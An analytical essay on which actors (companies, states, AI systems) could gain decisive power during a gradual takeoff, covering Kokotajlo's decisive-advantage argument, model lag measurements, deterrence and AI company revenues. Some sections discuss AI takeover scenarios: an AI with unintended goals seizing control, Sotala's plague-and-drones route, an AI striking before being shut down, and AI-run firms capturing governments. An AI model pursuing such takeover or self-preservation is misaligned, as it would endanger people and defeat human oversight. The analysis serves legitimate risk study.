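# Which actors gain decisive power during a gradual transition to transformative AI

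## What a gradual transition is and what counts as decisive power

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some researchers expect it to arrive over several years of fast progress, and expect weaker systems to change work, war and government before the strongest ones exist. Such a gradual transition would give many institutions time to act. Companies could buy up computing power, armies could take over laboratories, courts could forbid certain actions, and a president or prime minister could try to command all of them. An actor would have decisive power if it could overrule everyone else, though it's possible that no one will gain that ability.

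The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. A gradual takeoff takes years and has large visible effects before the most powerful systems exist. Writers also call it "slow" or "soft", but they do not all mean the same length of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes or days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sets out that scale in a review for the research organisation RAND. Language models largely drafted the review, and its human authors checked it. Much of what people now call a slow takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

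A gradual transition would not feel slow either. Tom Davidson, who modelled how AI might speed up its own development, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of his work on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply.

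The pace of the transition affects who gains power because it determines how many actors have time to respond. If the first powerful AI leaves everyone else behind within days, whoever owns it controls what follows. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more effort they should put into steering governments and companies, because these institutions will still matter when powerful systems arrive.

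### Christiano's growth test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that many later authors use. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

If output grows at a steady annual rate *g* and doubles in *T* years, then (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1. Doubling in four years therefore takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles output in roughly 23 years.

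So even the "slow" branch of the test describes growth without precedent. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post built on the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of past output, lists the successive doublings of the world economy since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the second about 600, though the early entries are rough guesses. By the twentieth century a doubling took 40 years, then 20. The fastest on the list took 15 years and ended in 1975, and doublings have since slowed to 20 years or more. A four-year doubling would be nearly four times as fast as the record.

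The test can also be applied to history. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one, though he notes that the records are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 come close, but output had fallen in the two centuries before, so some of that growth may have been recovery.

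Other authors build growth into the definition of transformative AI. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecasting model, defines it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. Ten times today's rate is 30% a year. At that rate the economy doubles every 2.6 years, a pace between Christiano's two thresholds. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes her definition but argues that world output is overrated as a measure of when AI arrives and how fast it takes off.

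One problem with using growth as a measure is that a far more powerful technology may raise output only slightly more. Suppose AI makes half of all goods, by value, ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone, while people go on buying the same mix. The mix now costs 55% of what it did, so the economy can produce about 1.8 times as much of it. If AI instead makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the mix costs just over 50% of the old price, and output rises by a factor of about 2.0. Christiano's test is still useful for specifying what people disagree about, but a growth figure is a poor guide to who holds power.

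### Capability and diffusion

Capability is what the best existing systems can do, and diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use. Sarma and colleagues divide the path more finely into three stages: a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), it is deployed in widely used products, and it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. Bostrom's scale measures the first stage and Christiano's test measures the last, so two people who apply them to the same events can disagree about whether the takeoff was gradual.

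In the past, the gaps between the stages have been long. Factories in the United States began to install electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot changes much less than rebuilding a factory. Getting regulatory approval, settling liability, retraining workers and construction all take time, however capable the software is. People who expect fast diffusion reply that sufficiently capable AI could work on these obstacles itself, and evidence from today's weaker systems cannot settle whether it could.

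In a takeoff, AI capabilities can advance abruptly while their use spreads gradually. If AI systems automate most of the research that produces better AI, a laboratory could make years of progress in months while its customers keep using older products. Outsiders would then learn little about how far ahead it was until it chose to deploy a newer system.

The reverse can also happen, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. An AI sector can grow steadily for years and stay too small to show up in the total. Take an AI sector that makes up 0.02% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. After three years total output is only about 29% higher than at the start. In the fourth year it more than doubles. The AI sector grew at exactly the same rate throughout, and yet this world fails Christiano's test, because no four-year doubling came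 before the one-year doubling. (The figures are illustrative, and tenfold growth every year is extreme.)

In a mixed case, progress is gradual up to some threshold and sudden after it. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, an entry in a personal research wiki, suggests treating the shape of progress before takeoff and the speed of takeoff as separate questions, since people who argue about "slow" and "fast" are often answering different ones. The entry quotes Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who finds it extremely implausible that high-level AI will arrive before AI that is "potentially-strategically-decisive" in the hands of clever, well-resourced people. If he is right, some actor could gain decisive power before anyone builds a superintelligence.

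These distinctions affect who stands to gain. If capability improves quickly but spreads slowly, that favours people who are inside the leading laboratory or can get inside. Slow improvement and wide spread favour firms with customers and data centres, and the officials who decide where people may use the technology.

### Decisive advantage, and the choice to use it

Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that the advantage is relative to its time, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. It also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a state that can wreck its rivals may not be able to rule them unless it is safe from every attack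 they could mount now or later.

Decisive power is the ability to determine how the transition goes, in one country or worldwide, even if every other actor is opposed. It is broader than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is its strongest form. A faction that could impose its choices on a single country would have decisive power there, even if it were nowhere near dominating the world.

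An advantage of this kind need not produce a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* presents a singleton largely as a possible remedy that could prevent arms races and stop a state, an elite group or an individual from using a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else. On this view, the agency at the top could be a democratic world government or a dictator.

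The standard historical case is the American nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes how people at the time seriously discussed building up the arsenal and then using it or threatening other powers with it. The United States did neither, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* draws the same parallel and connects it to the "pivotal act", the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for unilaterally using an aligned AI to halt all competing projects.

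It is less clear that the American nuclear monopoly was decisive at all. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One participant argued that the United States could have taken over the world by dropping a few bombs on Soviet cities and resupplying quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, had good air defences, and might have overrun the rest of Europe. A third raised Bostrom's point that a risk-averse government would probably decline a gamble with even odds of supremacy and ruin, whereas an AI indifferent to risk might accept it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found it hard to do so.

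Her remark matters here because an advantage rarely belongs to a single person. Before "the United States" or "the leading company" can use a lead, particular people have to agree to use it, and others have to carry out their orders. An actor may also have a decisive advantage without knowing it, or know it and wait to use it.

Waiting is safe only until the point of no return, after which other actors can no longer change the outcome. This point can pass unnoticed and need not coincide with a seizure of power. If a country's defences depend so heavily on a company's systems that the government cannot safely switch them off, the government may have passed the point years before the company refuses an order. Growth statistics will not show when the point of no return has passed, because it could come well before output accelerates or some time after.

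### Wealth, force and legal authority

An actor in a gradual transition can draw power from wealth, force and legal authority. Wealth includes the computing hardware that AI runs on, and it buys researchers, electricity and allies. Force is the capacity to coerce people and to destroy or seize things. Legal authority is the recognised right to permit, forbid, tax, license and command. In ordinary times the three support one another. Law protects property, taxes pay for soldiers, and soldiers and police enforce the law.

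In the 2014 reading group, Christiano doubted that a firm could turn economic success directly into control. He wrote that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a ten-thousandfold gain would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. This argument assumes that the state stays militarily stronger while the firm grows rich, which is less certain if the firm supplies the AI that the army runs on.

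The actors differ in what they hold and in whose cooperation they need.

| Actor | What it holds | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models | The models, the research staff, first use of each new system | Chips, electricity, investors, permission to operate |
| Chip and cloud owners | Hardware that others need to train and run models | Paying customers, factories, export licences |
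| Security bodies: defence ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and the offices that coordinate them | Weapons, surveillance, secrecy | Budgets, lawful orders, models that companies build |
| Regulators and courts | Licences, injunctions, penalties | Compliance, and police when compliance fails |
| Heads of government | Command of the executive, appointments, emergency powers | Officials and soldiers who obey |
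| AI systems | Speed, numbers, whatever access people give them | Hardware and electricity, at first under human control |

AI systems belong in the table because they could pursue aims that nobody chose for them. They also affect every other row, because much of the right-hand column consists of people who can refuse to cooperate, and AI may be able to do their jobs.

### What the extra years do to a lead

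The main dispute is whether a gradual takeoff keeps rivals roughly level or gives one of them time to pull ahead unopposed.

The argument for expecting closely matched rivals is that a slightly worse version of any technology usually comes first and is nearly as useful, so nobody holds the only powerful AI. In Issawiki's reconstruction of Christiano's reasoning, the runners-up have systems almost as good as the leader's, so they can resist fairly effectively, and they soon reach the leader's current level, even if the leader has advanced by then. In the 2014 discussion, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

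Critics focus on the phrase "even if the leader has moved on". Kokotajlo argues that a lead of a fixed number of months gives a bigger advantage when technology advances faster, so a gradual but rapid takeoff could still put one side in a winning position. A leader also has years to gather chips, government contracts and legal exemptions, in steps so small that no rival thinks any one of them is worth fighting. Yudkowsky objects that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once someone has found the right quantity to plot, even if it didn't look smooth to people at the time.

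Military writers have not settled the question either. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that a first mover with superintelligence could gain a weapon that disables an enemy's command systems and gets past its cyber defences, but notes that when such AI might arrive and how much it would change are still debated.

An actor's chance of gaining decisive power in a gradual takeoff depends a good deal on whether its rivals use the warning they get. Christiano conceded in 2014 that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but said he would be quite surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. That is a prediction about how armies, agencies and legislatures behave under pressure, and slow technical progress does not guarantee that they will prepare.

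## When a technological lead becomes decisive

In a gradual takeoff, a lead has to last for years before anyone can use it to overrule the rest of the world. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is the best-known argument that one could last that long. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world. He worried mainly that an AI in the leading project would have goals its makers had not intended. He thought a project that kept control of its AI might refrain from taking over, or might use its strength to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

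### Kokotajlo's 2019 argument

Kokotajlo began by claiming that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points above the entire world of 1910. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points higher wins about 90% of the time. He pointed to aircraft, colonial conquest and warships, where one ship of a new type could sink a whole fleet of the old type. He argued that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in its way.

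He then calculated how long 30 years of progress would take at a faster pace. At 10 times the pace it would take 3 years, and at 100 times the pace 0.3 years, or about four months. Technology companies often lead their rivals by that much, so on this argument an ordinary commercial lead could become a decisive one.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to challenge the common view that a decisive lead requires innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. If there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has 100 secret ideas and the runner-up has 50, the leader can use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,050, even though the rest of the world produces far more ideas than the leader does. Each project's progress depends on the ideas it can use, so the leader also adds to its secrets faster than the runner-up.

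For a technological lead to become decisive, the leading project has to keep its secrets and someone has to fund its research. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while technological progress sped up enormously, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year when Kokotajlo wrote, and its parent company kept funding it. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a leading project for about five years.

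In his example, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition, and the front-runner's one-year lead shrinks to six months as information gets out. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but his multiplier gives only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were about 60 times faster, so the example works only in the upper part of his range.

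### The historical analogies

Commenters objected that the Germany of 1939 could not have fought without the economy of 1939, because its army needed fuel, steel and munitions in amounts and qualities that the industry of 1910 could not supply, and it had no large reserves. Its tanks would have won battles until they ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, or rebuilt its industry in a year or two and then conquered the world. Neither side tested its claim against production figures, so the thought experiment is weak evidence for a threshold of exactly 30 years.

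The objection applies differently to AI. The factories and power stations a leading AI project needs exist, unlike those a time traveller to the past would need, but many belong to other people, who can refuse to supply it. A lead that depends on imported equipment lasts only if the suppliers keep selling or the leader can replace them.

A further problem with the naval example is that the new type of warship made old fleets obsolete, including that of the country that invented it. Every country with good shipyards could then build the new type, and the race began again from nearly level positions. In such a race, being able to build matters more than having the design first.

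Britain is the obvious test case because it led the Industrial Revolution but did not conquer the world. Kokotajlo recalled, without checking, that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and skilled people anyway. He attributed the failure to England having to keep secrets across a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company has to keep them within one organisation for a few years. The distinction is reasonable, but it also means that the Industrial Revolution provides no example of the kind of hoarding his argument needs.

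Countries with a 30-year technological lead have also failed to win wars. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The United States had a vast technological advantage but still lost politically.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a worse flaw himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas only the leader has and the time rivals need to catch up. When everyone innovates 10 times faster, a one-year lead takes 10 times as many secret ideas. A lead in time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, unless the leader's stock of secret ideas grows just as fast.

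He compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds ahead, the distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which represents public research, the distance still grows slightly, but the time gap becomes much smaller.

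A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose the world produces 100 new ideas a year. A 3-year lead is then 300 ideas, and the 30-year lead that was supposed to be decisive is 3,000. If progress becomes 10 times faster, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas are worth only 0.3 years. The leader still needs 3,000 ideas to dominate, so it has to add 2,700 to its stock. How long that takes depends on the share of all new ideas that it makes and keeps to itself:

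years needed = 2,700 / (share kept × new ideas per year)

| Pace of progress | Leader keeps 10% of new ideas | Leader keeps 30% of new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 27 years | 9 years |
| 100 times faster | 2.7 years | 0.9 years |

The numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumptions that nothing leaks, no rival rediscovers a secret, the pace stays constant and all ideas are equally useful.

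Whether the leader can gain a decisive lead therefore depends mostly on where the pace falls within Kokotajlo's range of 10 to 100. A leader with four years must add 675 ideas a year, which is more than two thirds of the world's output at 10 times the pace but less than 7% at 100 times. The head start matters much less. A leader that began with no secrets would need 3 years instead of 2.7 in the bottom left cell of the table, and 1 year instead of 0.9 in the cell beside it.

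Kokotajlo concluded that his central argument had failed and that the corrected version supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely research is spread, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage, and a gradual takeoff usually involves many projects. He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. In the worked example, the corporation succeeds at 100 times the pace but not at 10 times, unless the takeoff lasts nine years.

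He also admitted that his model was rough, and that it would probably be better to tie the threshold to ideas instead of time. Another complication is that later ideas in a field may be harder to find than early ones. A newly opened field could then produce a burst of progress followed by a plateau, and different projects could lead in different fields.

Many people still expect a small lead to grow without limit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and contrasts it with two others, one predicting that humans will lose control of superintelligence and the other predicting mainly that AI will replace workers. In the dominance doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, and whoever reaches that stage first keeps pulling further ahead. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a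 lead of only months could be decisive if progress is fast enough.

In Kokotajlo's model, this is a claim about the leader's share of research. If a company's own AI systems do most of the world's useful research and it keeps the results secret, public research no longer moves everyone forward at the same rate. The doctrine therefore requires both rapid automation and successful secrecy. If several companies automate research within a few months of each other, each does only part of the total research, and the lead, measured in time, may not grow at all.

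### What lengthens a lead and what shortens it

Hoarding discoveries lengthens a lead because only the leader can build on them. Kokotajlo's review lists other advantages. Large companies with a technological lead often lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out. The best-known project can more easily attract talent and investment, and a popular product brings in data that can improve the next version.

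A company that refuses to sell its best technology, however, gives up income, while rivals that sell theirs can spend the proceeds on computers and researchers. In 2019 this did not look like a serious problem, since rich backers could cover years of losses, but it could become one in a very fast-growing economy. Investors rich enough to fund a leading project at the start might, three years later, have far less money than those who had invested in companies selling AI.

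A company can get around this by selling the use of a system while keeping its design secret, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies do the same when customers send questions to a model on the company's own computers. This secrecy is incomplete, because a rival can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Wider sales give rivals more answers to train on.

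Spying, hacking and defections can also shorten a lead. But a rival that obtains a leader's code may need months to understand it, by which time the leader has written something better. Faster AI could shorten this delay too. Whether the leader stays ahead depends on whether copying speeds up as much as invention does, and Kokotajlo said he was not particularly confident about that.

The other projects could also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be hard to form. He argued that AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and that sharing it is harder than agreeing on a trade embargo. He also argued that a large coalition would leak secrets to the leader more readily than the leader, as a single company, would leak them to the coalition. If a coalition did succeed, it would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. His argument is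 weaker if progress depends mainly on computing hardware and electricity, which governments can deny to a rival without sharing secrets.

### Measured leads

Current leads can be measured, at least among released models. One way is to compare closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the older closed one.

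The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their best systems, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of benchmark by measuring the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. Across 17 benchmarks, this lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. These figures could be too high, because some testers run open models through outside providers whose versions may perform slightly worse.

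Cybersecurity matters especially because it has direct military uses. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on end-to-end attacks against simulated networks. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute warns against generalizing to other abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's cyber index.

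The lag between countries is similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about 8 months behind the frontier. These estimates are not independent of the open-weight results, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. When *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with Chinese open models alone, the results from mid-2024 onwards were almost the same.

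Other reports describe the United States and China as nearly level, such as Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A small gap in scores can still correspond to a lag of several months. The size of the lag also depends on how it is defined. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing a lagging model with the next higher-scoring one gives a different lag than comparing it with the next lower-scoring one. Fitting smooth curves to both countries' scores over time avoids this choice.

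Lags of four to ten months fall at the lower end of the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo once thought decisive. After his correction they look less decisive, because they describe leads at today's pace. They do suggest how quickly rivals reproduce a leader's work. If rivals reproduce each idea six months after the leader finds it, the leader never holds more than half a year of its own output as secrets. In the worked example, at 10 times the pace, a leader that produced every new idea in the world would hold only 500 secrets. At 100 times the pace, it would have to produce 60% of all new ideas to hold 3,000.

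If copying sped up along with research, the leader's stock would not grow at all. The stock would grow faster than in this calculation if the leader stopped releasing its best models, because rivals would have less to imitate. The most important lead may therefore be in systems that the leading company has not released.

### States and companies

Christiano agreed that a major state could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted, as he had in 2014, that a company could do it. He argued that to have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would already need a large share of the world's spending, and would then be more like a coalition of states than a company.

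The lead an actor needs depends heavily on its economic size. A project that spends a billion dollars a year, about what DeepMind was losing in 2019, uses roughly 0.001% of world output. Its share would have to double almost 16 times to reach half, while a country that already produces a quarter of world output needs one doubling. Kokotajlo based his 30-year figure on great powers and accepted that a smaller actor would need a longer lead. Economic size isn't the only factor, though. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny force and, with the help of local allies, controlled the region about three years later.

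Governments can also hoard AI technology without losing the revenue they need to develop it. A company that sells nothing falls behind as its rivals earn more, but a government can tax the whole AI industry to fund a secret project. The project's budget then grows with the industry, and the project can use public research without publishing its own. Such a project fits Kokotajlo's model better than his original example of a company funded by investors.

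His reply to Christiano was that small bodies often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation taking over the United States government rather than fighting it, using AI-enhanced lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, probably after AI systems had already taken over the corporation. If that is possible, both men can be right, because a company may decide what a state does even if only a state can turn a technological lead into domination. Christiano's argument about resources doesn't rule this out, since persuading or deceiving a few hundred officials takes far fewer resources than matching an army.

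### Nuclear deterrence

A state with a large lead would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this argument in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. As long as a rival has second-strike capability, meaning it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own, a first strike is suicidal, and threats to the rival's territory or government carry a risk that no technological advantage removes. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits on what the United States can force Russia to do.

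AI could weaken deterrence by helping a country find and destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, by disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or by improving missile defence. Submarines are the hardest targets because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly works in seawater, and they are designed to be quieter than the noise around them. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find all of them at the same time. If a rival has a dozen at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding all twelve is only about 54%. At 99% for each, it rises to 89%, which still leaves about one chance in nine of missing at least one submarine and risking catastrophic retaliation.

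Defenders have cheap ways to make a first strike on their nuclear forces harder. They can play recorded submarine noise into the water, build decoy missile launchers, cover roads with netting or drive their real launchers faster. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the actual target, so a president would have to trust the country's survival to an untested system. Cyberattacks on command networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, since even deeply buried missile bunkers have to receive orders.

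Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view, in passages that Amadori and colleagues quote. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents, through better sensors and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. His argument depends on an enormous expansion of industry. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see the new factories, sensors and missile defences being built and have time to respond. Better analysis of intelligence that a country already collects would be much harder to notice. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI progress outpaces other states' ability to adapt, and that states could be temporarily vulnerable even without a very fast takeoff.

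Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong obstacle to world domination but a weaker one to other kinds of decisive power. It protects the vital interests of states that have nuclear weapons. It does much less to protect countries without them, and a nuclear state is unlikely to risk annihilation over the loss of a market or an ally. A technological leader might settle many questions about the transition without applying enough pressure to provoke a nuclear response.

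### An advantage in a single field

In all these arguments, the lead is general. Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued in 2016 that an AI might be able to take over with only a modest edge in one crucial ability, if its attack in that field could defeat humanity's defences. In his example, an AI that was better at biological warfare than the defenders, and moderately good at logistics and production, could cause plagues and then use legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure. On his account, a sudden jump to superhuman ability in everything would be enough for a takeover but isn't necessary.

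Sotala argued that attackers often have an advantage because they need to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. How capable an AI must be to gain decisive power also depends on its goals. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could accept the destruction of civilisation, while one that valued the happiness of living people would need a less destructive and probably more difficult plan. Human governments avoid using plagues as weapons partly because the disease could spread to their own populations, a restraint that might not apply to an AI. This route to power therefore favours AI systems over states and companies.

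An AI that relied on power stations run by humans would destroy itself if it killed everyone, so it would also need to be able to rebuild. Sotala allowed, though, that an AI might attack without being sure it could survive afterwards if it expected humans to shut it down soon. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on the essay, noted that the need for human workers will weaken as more infrastructure becomes automated. In a gradual takeoff, people would do much of that automation themselves, for commercial reasons, before any AI could exploit it.

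## How companies and countries gain power through revenue, computing and growth

AI developers automate work because customers pay for it, and they spend the income on their next models. If this cycle repeats often enough, a developer or its home country could become rich enough to outspend anyone who opposed it. Christiano doubted that a company could become that rich, because it would first need a large share of the world's spending.

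No company is close to that share, but the distance has shrunk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. That is roughly 0.06% of world output, so it would have to double almost ten times to reach half. The billion-dollar project of 2019 was almost 16 doublings away. (The comparison flatters Anthropic a little, since revenue includes money that goes straight to suppliers.)

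### From revenue to computing and back

The cycle starts when a developer releases a model that can do more paid work than the last one. Customers subscribe or pay for each use. Their payments, and the hope of much larger payments later, attract investors. The developer spends the revenue and investment on chips, data centres and electricity, which it needs to train new models and run existing ones. A better model then brings in more customers. Training and running models compete for computing, since a chip that is serving customers can't train the next model at the same time.

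Models have improved at a fairly steady rate as computing has increased. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. Together, these have the same effect as increasing computing more than tenfold every year. The number of copies of a model that developers can run also grows about 25 times a year, because the stock of chips for running them grows about 2.5 times and each copy becomes about ten times cheaper to run.

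Revenue has also grown quickly, though more slowly than training runs. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If a developer's spending tripled every year while its training runs grew 4.5-fold, the price of computing would have to fall by a third each year, or investors would have to cover the difference. Investors have been willing to do so so far, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest public share offering ever.

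OpenAI's sales in autumn 2026 showed the link between better models and revenue. They surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after the poorly received GPT-6.2. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target.

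OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so the figure reflects the current pace of sales rather than a full year's sales. Four quarters like the third would bring in $40 billion, less than the annualised figure of $50 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that an earlier figure of about $70 billion fell to $50 billion partly because of different accounting, but this is a weak source and the better-known outlets do not repeat the explanation.

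Quarterly results are a better guide. The losses below come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and the costs per dollar are calculated from them.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
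| Operating cost per dollar of revenue | About $2.09 | About $1.03 |
| Origin of the figures | Unnamed sources | The company |

Neither The Straits Times nor PYMNTS describes any of these figures as audited, and the two AI companies have historically counted revenue differently. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives the same total for OpenAI, but all the reports rely on what the company told its investors, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

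### Where the cycle can break

Price competition is the most immediate threat. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a million tokens from a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in less than three years. A developer that kept selling the same number of tokens at the same quality would have lost 99.8% of its revenue. To maintain its revenue, a developer has to sell far more tokens or offer something that rivals can't yet match. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as invoice processing, at half the price of two others in its range. Such cuts attract customers but also pass much of the benefit of better AI on to them.

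Imitation limits how long a developer can charge a premium. Open-weight models are only months behind, so the developer has little time to earn back the cost of training. A rival may not need to see the product to copy it. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of performance against computing, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

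Shortages of electricity and chips affect companies unequally. According to the 2025 estimate, the biggest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on electricity and other inputs, which would take about six years at 4.5-fold growth a year. A shortage would slow the cycle for the whole industry, but it could strengthen a developer that had already signed contracts for the scarce supplies, because its rivals would be short of computing however much money they had.

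Investors can also lose confidence. OpenAI has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue. The $130 billion it said it had on its balance sheet would cover about eight months of that spending. In late 2026 OpenAI settled for a smaller funding round than it had planned, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below its earlier target.

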